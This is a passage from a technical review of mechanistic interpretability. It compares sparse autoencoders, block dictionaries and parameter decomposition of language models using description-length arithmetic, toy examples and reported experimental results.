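| Code | Numbers sent | Dictionary entries | Published length | Length by the formula |
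|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 bits | 1,405 bits |
| Raw activation | 768 | none | 5,376 bits | 5,376 bits |
| One-hot code | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 bits | 2,006 bits |

The one-hot code gives every possible 128-token text its own dictionary entry. Naming an entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. The published length of 13,993 bits appears to be a mistake, because it is 1,999 multiplied by 7, while the formula adds 7.

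With the correct figure, the one-hot code looks shorter than the raw activations because the formula leaves out its dictionary, which is too large for anyone to send. A smaller lookup table could have one entry for each activation in a dataset of 300 million tokens. Naming an entry would take only 28 bits, but sending the entry itself would take 5,376 bits, and each entry is used for only one token, so the table saves nothing. The full two-part code, which counts the dictionary, therefore rules out the kind of lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues warned about. By contrast, the SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, or less than half a bit per token over the same dataset.

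The SAE's advantage over raw activations is smaller than it appears in the table, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair for this reason. An ideal code that is also allowed to lose 7% needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits per coordinate, or 1,473 bits in total. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from allowing this error.

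The SAE's own figure is also too high. The order in which the sender lists the 65 latents carries no information, and a code that ignores it needs only about 1,100 bits. The formula also charges 14.6 bits to name a latent that is active on every token, although the receiver could simply assume that it is on. A better code takes account of how often each latent is active. If a latent is active with probability p, the average cost of saying whether it is on is its entropy:

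H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero for a latent that is always on and peaks at one bit for one that is on half the time.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this principle to choose an SAE by fixing the largest acceptable error and training SAEs of many sizes that meet it. They then round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the error allows and keep the SAE with the shortest code. On images of handwritten digits, SAEs with many active latents divided the digits into small fragments, and very wide SAEs with few active latents mostly memorised whole digits. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

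### Two facts that tend to occur together

Let A mean that a text is in French and B that it is a contract. An SAE can have one latent for each fact and activate both on a French contract. It can also have three latents that never occur together, for "French only", "contract only" and "both". Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly. If A and B each have probability p, and both hold with probability q, the on/off costs are

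- two latents: 2H(p)
- three latents: 2H(p − q) + H(q)

The average number of active latents is 2p with two latents and 2p − q with three. Training for sparsity alone therefore always rewards the extra latent, even if the facts are independent. Description length does not. When each fact holds for 10% of texts, the costs in bits per text are:

| French texts that are contracts | Two latents | Three latents | One joint code |
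|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 24.6% | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| 50% | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

The extra latent starts to shorten the description when about a quarter of French texts are contracts, a correlation of only 0.16. The threshold correlation is lower for rarer facts. If each fact holds for 1% of texts, it is enough that 2.7% of the texts with one fact also have the other, a correlation of 0.017. For small probabilities, H(x) is close to x log₂(e/x), and substituting this into the two description lengths puts the threshold at e ≈ 2.7 times the overlap expected by chance. Many related topics in ordinary text probably exceed that. A combined latent therefore lengthens the description when the facts are unrelated, but can shorten it when rare facts are only weakly associated.

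The last column uses a single code for all four combinations of A and B. It is never longer than the others, and it is shorter than the two-latent code by exactly the mutual information between A and B, which the separability index minimises. But the sender must also describe the joint code, which has one more free probability than two separate codes. By a standard rule, describing a parameter fitted to n examples takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For a million texts that is about 10 bits, so mutual information of 0.00001 bits per text is enough to offset it. With enough data, a joint code is shorter for almost any two properties that are not perfectly independent, so the size of the saving is more informative than whether there is one.

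Ayonrinde and colleagues don't use an unrestricted joint code, because they want people to be able to understand each latent separately. They call this requirement *independent additivity*, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of their individual explanations. This requirement can't be derived from compression.

None of these code lengths depends on how the network uses the facts. If the two facts are independent, two latents give the shorter code, even if the network uses the facts only to compute the French contract flag, which is not a sum of one term per fact.

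### When one feature implies another

The overlap is greatest when one feature never occurs without the other. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies what SAEs do in this case. It distinguishes *feature absorption* from *feature splitting*, where a broad latent gives way to several narrower ones as the SAE grows. In absorption, a latent seems to represent a broad feature but fails to activate on some inputs that have it. A narrower latent activates on those inputs instead, and its direction includes the broad feature's direction.

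They demonstrated the cause in a toy model with four known features. A parent feature was active on 25% of inputs, and a child feature was active on 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE's parent latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. When the child occurred independently of the parent, the SAE recovered all four features perfectly.

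The on/off costs for this parent and child are easy to compute:

| Code | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child, coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Parent without child, and child (absorption) | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Parent, then child only if the parent is on | 0.30 | 0.992 |

Replacing the sparsity penalty with description length would not prevent absorption if the code still encoded each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose the code in the last row for cases such as "animal" and "bird". It removes the incentive for absorption because the sender transmits nothing about the child when the parent is off. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses theory to reach a similar conclusion about ordinary SAEs. A parent latent and a child latent are generally not a stable solution, but absorption makes them mutually exclusive, which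 is stable.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. The second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it is about five times as active. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The model was still using the "starts with S" feature, but the SAE had included it in the latent for "short".

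### Dictionaries made of blocks

An SAE has to divide a circle among several single directions. Fel and colleagues instead propose featurizers whose entries are blocks, which are groups of b directions that switch on or off together. An active block can produce any point in the subspace its directions span.

For each input, the featurizer computes b coordinates for every block. In two of the three versions, it keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the rest to zero. The third version shortens every block's vector by a learned amount, so any vector shorter than that amount becomes zero. Length is the natural criterion because it doesn't change when the axes within a block rotate, so no direction in the subspace is favored. The coordinates can be negative, which lets a block cover its whole subspace rather than only a wedge of it.

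Fel and colleagues tested the featurizers on artificial activations, each a sum of points from a few known shapes, such as lines, circles and spheres. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reproduced. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a possible 0.99, and an SAE scored about 0.53. Part of that gap comes from scoring each SAE latent separately, which lowers the score when several latents together represent a circle. In a separate toy experiment, Jerpelea and Ananthram also scored groups of SAE latents, formed after training from the latents' activity. Single latents scored 0.36, the best grouping method 0.65, and blocks 0.77. When the shapes tended to occur together, blocks still scored 0.77 but the best grouping method fell to 0.59.

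For real activations, where nobody knows the correct shapes, Fel and colleagues count bits:

total = log₂ C(G, k) + coordinates + residual + dictionary / N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks out of G. The residual is the number of bits needed to correct the featurizer's error to the agreed accuracy, and the bits needed to describe the dictionary are spread over N tokens. For an SAE with the same number of directions and active coordinates, the description must specify which kb of the Gb latents are active. With 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 active blocks, specifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits, while specifying the SAE's 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497.

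The researchers applied this count to DINOv3, a model that computes general-purpose representations of images. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because rounding the activations that much had little effect on image classification or segmentation. In the version whose blocks have perpendicular directions, every block size they tried above one gave a shorter description than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions usually gave the shortest.

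Two details weaken the result. The plots compare block sizes at a fixed number of entries, so a dictionary of three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions as a dictionary of single directions. In another version, where the directions within a block need not be perpendicular, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and that only the general advantage of blocks is reliable, not any particular size.

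The average block fills two to four dimensions, even when it has 16 available, as measured by *stable rank*, the ratio of the total variation to the variation along the strongest axis. But effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker axes, is about 10 for 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three versions. The typical block therefore has a few strong dimensions and several weaker ones.

The number of dimensions in a block also need not equal the number of variables it represents. In InceptionV1, an older image model, a single block represents the orientation of curves. As the orientation turns through a full circle, the activation circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three planes contain 89% of the block's variance, so one angle occupies at least six dimensions. All of this evidence comes from image models, and Fel and colleagues suspect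 that blocks would be a poor match for language.

### Seven days or one circle?

A shorter code need not match the shape of a feature. Suppose an ideal weekday feature has seven evenly spaced directions in a plane and a strength that varies between 0 and 1. The sender has already said that the token is a weekday and now has to specify the day and the strength.

Describing a weekday token with the two-dimensional block takes two coordinates of 7 bits each, or 14 bits. Describing it with seven single directions takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits for the day and 7 for the strength, or 9.8 bits. The SAE's dictionary needs five more directions than the block's, which add 26,880 bits at 768 coordinates per direction and 7 bits per coordinate. The seven-direction code saves 4.2 bits per token, so it makes up for the larger dictionary after about 6,400 weekday tokens. Beyond that point, seven separate entries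 give the shorter total description, although no rotation splits the representation of the week into independent coordinates.

Now suppose the angle is continuous. The block still needs 14 bits. With m evenly spaced single directions, the nearest one differs slightly from the true angle, and the average squared error is about (π/m)²/3 of the squared strength. Matching the accuracy of the block's two coordinates takes about 304 directions. Naming one takes 8.2 bits, which brings the total to 15.2 bits. The block's code is now shorter for every token, and its dictionary has 302 fewer directions.

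The result for the continuous angle also depends on the strength varying. If the strength never changed, a sender using single directions could leave it out and transmit only about 8 bits, and the saving would make up for the larger dictionary after a few hundred thousand tokens. A block with a better code could also send only the angle. Whether a feature has a shorter description as a block therefore depends on the code, the accuracy and the amount of data.

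Seven entries may even be a fair description of the real weekday feature, since Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters. But in the code, Monday and Tuesday are no more alike than Monday and Thursday. Only the table of directions contains the order of the days.

### Training may not find the shortest description

If features have different numbers of dimensions, the shortest description should use blocks of different sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested whether training would find such a description. Their artificial data contained 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes, and their dictionary had 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of one size, but training did not find that assignment with any of the four ways of choosing the active blocks.

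Selecting the blocks with the longest vectors assigned most of the straight lines to three-dimensional blocks, because vectors with more coordinates tend to be longer. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's dimension favoured one-dimensional blocks instead. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension, a simple version of description length, also failed, as did replacing the comparison between blocks with learned thresholds. Jerpelea and Ananthram think that features attach to blocks early in training, and that gradient descent can't move them later because the move would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

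Blocks of equal size have a milder version of the problem. Every shape ended up in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so none was impossible to recover. In other runs, some shapes were divided between two nearly perpendicular blocks. Making overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. The length of a trained dictionary's code is therefore only an upper limit on the shortest possible length. If a dictionary with separate parts gives a longer code than one with joint parts, training may be the cause.

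### Are there atomic features?

If the shortest sparse description were unique, its entries would be good candidates for indivisible parts. Peng and colleagues proved a result of this kind. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of *atoms*, which are feature directions with non-negative strengths, and that at most K of the M atoms are active at once. Their theorem has two more conditions:

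- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, in the true dictionary or in any competing one.
- Every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all the combinations.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary reproduces every activation exactly with fewer than K active entries. The true dictionary, in some order, is the only exact dictionary with M entries and at most K active. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K of them. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. That person then needs a second word, meaning "without the sidewalk", to describe a tree alone, so the invented word saves nothing.

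The conditions exclude some features that matter here. If K is at least two, seven weekday directions in one plane cannot all be atoms, because any three directions in a plane can cancel. The opposite latents that Sun and colleagues describe for the two ends of a single quantity also cancel. The second condition would require every pair of alternatives, such as Monday and Tuesday, to be active together. In response to the evidence for circles and other shapes, Peng and colleagues argue that correlations between the strengths of ordinary atoms can produce such shapes, and they recover shapes for dates and colours from small sets of SAE latents.

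Real SAEs are too small and too inaccurate for an exact theorem to apply, so Peng and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Under somewhat different conditions on the data, a well-trained SAE with m latents recovers every atom whose frequency is high enough relative to the total frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore recover the atoms that smaller ones do, plus some rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If the frequency of the atom ranked i falls as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only in proportion to √m.

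The team tested this on two models that convert whole texts into vectors, using SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared activity instead of direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, used as a baseline, shared at most 15% and usually about 1%, so similar datasets alone are unlikely to explain the matches.

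The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE. For one of the two models, the latent that best matched "begins with the letter a" was active on these shares of inputs with each prefix:

| Latents in the SAE | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by analogy with molecules. A small SAE has room for one latent for the whole family. A medium one uses fewer active latents by combining the parent with each child, so its "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 of the "ab" atom plus 0.36 of the "a" atom. A large one has room for the parent and the children separately. But the largest SAE could use 128 latents per text, compared with 32 for the smaller two. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Too tight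 a limit on active latents may therefore cause splitting even when the dictionary is large enough.

### Evidence that latents keep splitting

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of indivisible features. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already represented, but these could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

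One way to test whether an SAE's latents can be split further is to train a *meta-SAE*, which takes the latents' directions as its data and rewrites each as a sum of a few shared directions. In one experiment, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents was trained on the directions of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 latents. It used about four of its own latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, when chance was 20%.

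Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty for combined latents. In their example of three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every combination with two active at a time, while nine combined latents, such as "blue square", need only one. Minimising description length instead can still favour the combined latents. If each input contains one colour and one shape, chosen independently and uniformly, recording which latents are on takes 6H(1/3) ≈ 5.5 bits per input with six latents and 9H(1/9) ≈ 4.5 bits with nine. In a 768-dimensional layer, this saving would offset the bits needed to describe the three extra directions after about 16,000 inputs. The result differs from the one for independent French texts and contracts because exactly one colour and one shape are always present, and a code that treats latents separately cannot use that fact.

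The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% is compatible with the molecular account, in which "Einstein" combines shared parents with something specific to Einstein. The account also predicts that latents will stop breaking down if an SAE is large enough and is allowed to use enough of them at once. Peng and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among the latents for prefixes that begin with "a", the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. Training a meta-SAE on their largest dictionaries would test the prediction more directly.

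Instability between training runs is harder to reconcile with atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. If most latents were atoms, changing the random seed should have had much less effect. However, Peng and colleagues studied a different kind of activation and have yet to test the residual stream. Rare atoms might also vary between runs while common ones persist, which the approximate theorem allows.

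These percentages also depend on how researchers match latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent still points almost entirely in the direction of the "a" atom, so it would count as persistent by direction, although it misses most of the inputs it should cover. The 60% and 66% based on activity are therefore more informative for detecting splits than the figures based on direction.

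Accurate reconstruction cannot replace such comparisons. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with a known dictionary, in which some features occurred only together with others. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the whole dictionary. Most of their latents matched no true feature, and the SAEs did not simply merge the related features, although the theory of the best possible sparse code predicts that they would.

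## Can a network's weights be divided into parts that can be removed in any combination?

The length of a code for activations doesn't depend on how the network uses them. *Parameter decomposition* instead divides the weights, the fixed numbers that turn one activation into the next. Researchers test the division by removing parts of the weights and checking whether the output changes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and tried it on toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose a whole language model this way.

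### Why look at the weights?

Methods that start from activations usually explain a computation by imitating it. For example, a *transcoder* is a wide, sparse network that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers then study the transcoder in place of the MLP. But the transcoder has many more hidden units, so it may compute the output in a way that the MLP could not.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained to preserve a model's final output had learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs they replaced. The team replaced all four MLPs of a small language model and trained some of the transcoders on residual streams that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. At best, these transcoders raised the loss by only 0.32. They raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original model's clean activations, which should have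 been easier.

Splitting the weights into parts avoids this problem, because any selection of the parts adds up to a set of weights the original architecture could have. But a weight matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a strict test of which sums are informative.

### Removal in any combination

The decomposition writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

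Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a *parameter subcomponent*. It measures how much of the direction V is present in the incoming activation and adds that much of the direction U to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the remainder, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to the original weights.

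A second network learns to predict the *causal importance* g of every subcomponent on every token. The value of g should be 1 if removing the subcomponent would change the model's output and 0 if not. Δ always has importance 0. To test the predictions, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays intact, and one with g = 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The model's output should be the same for every permitted choice of masks.

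There are too many possible masks to try them all, so training uses some random masks and some from an *adversary*, an optimiser that adjusts the masks in small steps to damage the output as much as possible. Other terms in the training loss keep Δ small and reward using few subcomponents on each token.

This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose part A adds 5 to a logit and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test.

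The difference matters most for the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues warn about, which has a separate component for every training text. One extra component can make the components sum to the original weights. The table passes the weaker test because the output is perfect when only a text's own component is switched on. But nothing ensures that the other components are harmless on that text, so switching on a few of them as well generally spoils the output.

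We can work through a small example by hand using the weekday circle. Suppose a layer copies the circle's two coordinates unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity matrix I. Let x₁ to x₇ be seven evenly spaced points at distance 1 from the centre, and give each day its own subcomponent xᵢxᵢᵀ, with importance 1 on that day and 0 on the others. The seven subcomponents add up to 3.5 I, so Δ must be −2.5 I.

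| Parts switched on when the input is Monday | Output |
|---|---|
| Monday's subcomponent | Monday's point |
| all seven and Δ | Monday's point |
| all seven | 3.5 times Monday's point |
| Monday's and Δ | −1.5 times Monday's point |
| Monday's and Tuesday's | 1.47 times as far out, turned 19 degrees towards Tuesday |

The seven-way split gives the right output in the first two rows and the wrong output in the rest. A split into two subcomponents, one for each coordinate, passes the test because Δ is zero and the layer has nothing else to remove. So for a layer that only copies the circle, the seven separate directions that gave the shorter code for activations fail this test.

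However, any pair of perpendicular axes gives two rank-one matrices that add up to I, so the two coordinates aren't necessarily real parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that parameter decomposition always represents a mechanism of rank greater than one as several subcomponents, whose individual values are meaningless because only their sum matters. The number of subcomponents shows how many dimensions the mechanism uses, not how many parts it has.

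### Splitting a sum and keeping a conjunction

The training loss treats a sum differently from a conjunction. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues used, a subcomponent with importance 1 on n tokens of a batch and 0 on the rest has a cost proportional to

n + ½ n log₂(1 + n)

The second term penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Otherwise, training could combine unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent without increasing the loss.

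Take a neuron that reads a ("in French") and b ("a contract"). Suppose each fact holds for 100 of 1,000 texts, independently, so that 10 texts are French contracts. The neuron's incoming weights can form one subcomponent that reads both facts or two that read one each. Counting each text as one token, the costs are:

| Neuron's output | Subcomponents | Texts on which each is important | First term only | Full cost |
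|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | one | 190 | 190 | 910 |
| a + b | two | 100 | 200 | 866 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | one | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | two | 10 | 20 | 55 |

For the sum, two subcomponents give a lower total than one, but only because of the second term. For the flag that marks French contracts, removing either input matters only when the text is both French and a contract. Two subcomponents would therefore always be important together, so one gives a lower total. An ideal decomposition would use two subcomponents for the sum and one for the conjunction that sets the flag.

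But an undivided subcomponent is not necessarily a conjunction. If every French text were a contract and every contract were in French, the method would also favor a single subcomponent for the sum. In the discussion of their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the method could not separate circuits that the model always uses together. They also expect trouble if a layer contains many circuits that the model uses at every position of every prompt.

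The number of parts found can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey searched a language model for only the subcomponents needed for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77. In a decomposition based on the full range of training text, the same two prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents. The first count is smaller partly because mechanisms that always work together on the two prompts can merge into one subcomponent.

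### A small language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues did that full decomposition on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token embeddings. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. Processing an average token takes 205 of these, or 2.1%.

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
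| original model | 2.71 |
| every subcomponent, without Δ | 2.72 |
| random masks | 2.84 |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Random masks, which leave many of the subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant partly on, give a lower loss than removing them all. These subcomponents must therefore still contribute something.

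The decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active pieces, under three ways of counting them. The comparison favoured the decomposition because it was trained to match the model's final output, while each transcoder was trained to match the output of its own layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. In one matched comparison, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and the decomposition by 0.42. But the decomposition's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 whether the researchers replaced one MLP or all four, and whether the replaced layers received clean activations or ones with earlier errors.

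It also avoided the kind of splitting that affects SAEs. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this comparison. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The number of subcomponents was much more stable across runs than the subcomponents themselves. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting weights and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the U directions, 0.52 for the V directions and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrices, compared with 0.81 for the directions of ordinary per-layer transcoders.

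Mechanisms of higher rank would explain some of this disagreement, since their individual subcomponents are arbitrary. If so, grouping the subcomponents that belong together should restore the agreement, but it only raised the figure for whole matrices from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping may be poor, or the network may have many different decompositions that are equally faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. If the network does have many such decompositions, a subcomponent could pass the test without being one of the network's unique building blocks.

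### How much robustness is enough?

The researchers measured robustness by giving the adversary more and more steps to find harmful masks. They recorded the *KL divergence* between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It is the average of log(p/q) over all possible tokens, weighted by p, where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the masked model's.

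| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than random guessing, even though the adversary has changed only parts that were supposed to be wholly or partly unimportant. The decomposition does not meet the requirement that its parts can be removed in any combination.

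Requiring even limited robustness affects how many subcomponents are needed. For the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. The smallest set of subcomponents the researchers found that could produce this prediction with all the others switched off had 14 members. This set failed completely once an adversary could switch other subcomponents back on. For the slightly simpler prompt "< u", the researchers needed 162 subcomponents when their search included the adversary.

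Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of removals would reject some good decompositions. When a layer holds many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity, with random signs. The total typically has a magnitude of about 0.3, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that removes only the 500 or so negative contributions raises the total to about 5, which changes the output even though none of those circuits was doing anything useful on that input.

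To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. The signs of the noise differ between texts, so settings that exploit the noise on one text should mostly fail on another. The figures in the table already include this restriction. With tens of thousands of settings to adjust, the adversary may still exploit some noise, but a divergence of 40 suggests the decomposition also has systematic faults. The researchers think much higher robustness is achievable.

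They do not know how much robustness is necessary. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people might realistically make when studying or editing the model. They also want explanations of single texts to combine. If a decomposition is robust enough, the parts needed for one text and the parts needed for another can all be on at once and still give the right output for both.

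A decomposition can pass the test and still omit backups. Removing a backup does no harm while the main part stays, so a decomposition can pass by marking only the main part as important. Training favours this because it leaves fewer important parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed that this happens in a small network they had trained to do the same job twice. They also found preliminary signs of it in the parts of the language model that process CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages.

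Newer work has dropped the removal test from training. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters and tie each weight component to a feature of the activations. They tried adding the losses that train components to sum to the original weights and the network to survive ablation, but found "mixed or negative effects" and left both out. To test how interpretable the components were, they showed a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for their components from a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for those that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues found in the same matrix. The new components are easier to interpret, but they aren't trained so that the inactive ones can be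 removed in any combination.

### Do the parts interact inside neurons?

Weights can divide cleanly while the computation does not. Each MLP neuron adds up contributions from many subcomponents and passes the total through a curved function, so the effect of one contribution can depend on the others. Studies of attention heads measure interactions by ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues instead estimate how much opportunity two subcomponents c and d have to interact:

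I(c, d) = [Σᵢ |Uᵢc| |Uᵢd| / Σᵢ Uᵢc²] × [Σₜ sₜc sₜd / Σₜ sₜc²]

Here Uᵢc is the weight with which c writes to neuron i, and sₜc is the size of c's activation on token t times its causal importance there. The first factor is large if the two subcomponents write strongly to the same neurons, and the second is large if they are strongly active on the same tokens. Every subcomponent has a score of 1 with itself.

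In the first MLP, most scores are much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones are between subcomponents in the same group, and many others involve a few subcomponents that score highly with almost all the others. The second MLP has many more large scores, and the researchers suspect that their decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological".

They had some reason to expect mostly small scores. If an MLP stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic with months, any interaction between the two circuits risks corrupting both, so training should discourage it. They presume the exceptions include subcomponents that are nearly always active, which would interact with almost everything else.

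The scores can't confirm this, because frequent activity alone raises them. Suppose d is active on every token and c on a tenth of them, both with strength 1 when active, and they write to the same neurons with equal weights. Then I(c, d) = 1 and I(d, c) = 0.1. An always-active subcomponent with large weights therefore gets high scores in the rows of all the others, whatever the neurons do with its contribution.

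The score also doesn't account for the shape of the neuron's activation function. The neurons in this model use GELU, which is curved near zero and almost a straight line for large positive inputs. Suppose c and d each add 1 to a neuron's input. If the input is otherwise 0, the neuron's output is 0 with neither, 0.84 with one and 1.95 with both, so together they add 0.27 more than the sum of their separate effects. If the input is otherwise 5, the outputs are almost exactly 5, 6 and 7, so there is almost no interaction, but I(c, d) is the same as in the first case.

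Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure "crude and imprecise" and note that it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output. Testing their presumption would require an experiment that removes an always-active subcomponent together with another subcomponent.

### Grouping by description length

A mechanism that spans several matrices, or that needs more than one dimension, appears in the decomposition as several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group them by description length, this time for weights instead of activations. If there are k groups, and group i contains rᵢ subcomponents and is important on sᵢ tokens, the total length is

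Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Identifying an important group among k groups takes log₂ k bits, and α sets how much each subcomponent in that group adds to the description length. A group counts as important whenever any of its members does. The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, choosing at random but strongly preferring the merges that shorten the description most. The final grouping is the one reached when further merging no longer shortens the description.

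Consider two subcomponents that are important equally often, and let q be the probability that one is important when the other is. Keeping them apart means naming both whenever they are important together. Merging them means describing both even when only one is needed. Merging is shorter if

α < ½ log₂ k · q / (1 − q)

With 10,000 groups, this requires q to be above 13% if α is 1, above 60% if α is 10, and above 94% if α is 100. The researchers did not tune α carefully, so their groups are weak evidence about which subcomponents form a unit. The procedure also compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, as the queries and keys of an induction head do.

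Subcomponents are grouped into mechanisms only after training, so the removal test is stricter than it needs to be. If two subcomponents of one mechanism cancel on some input, the whole mechanism could be removed there without changing the output. But the test can remove one without the other, so both count as important. A multidimensional mechanism may therefore seem active more often than it is.

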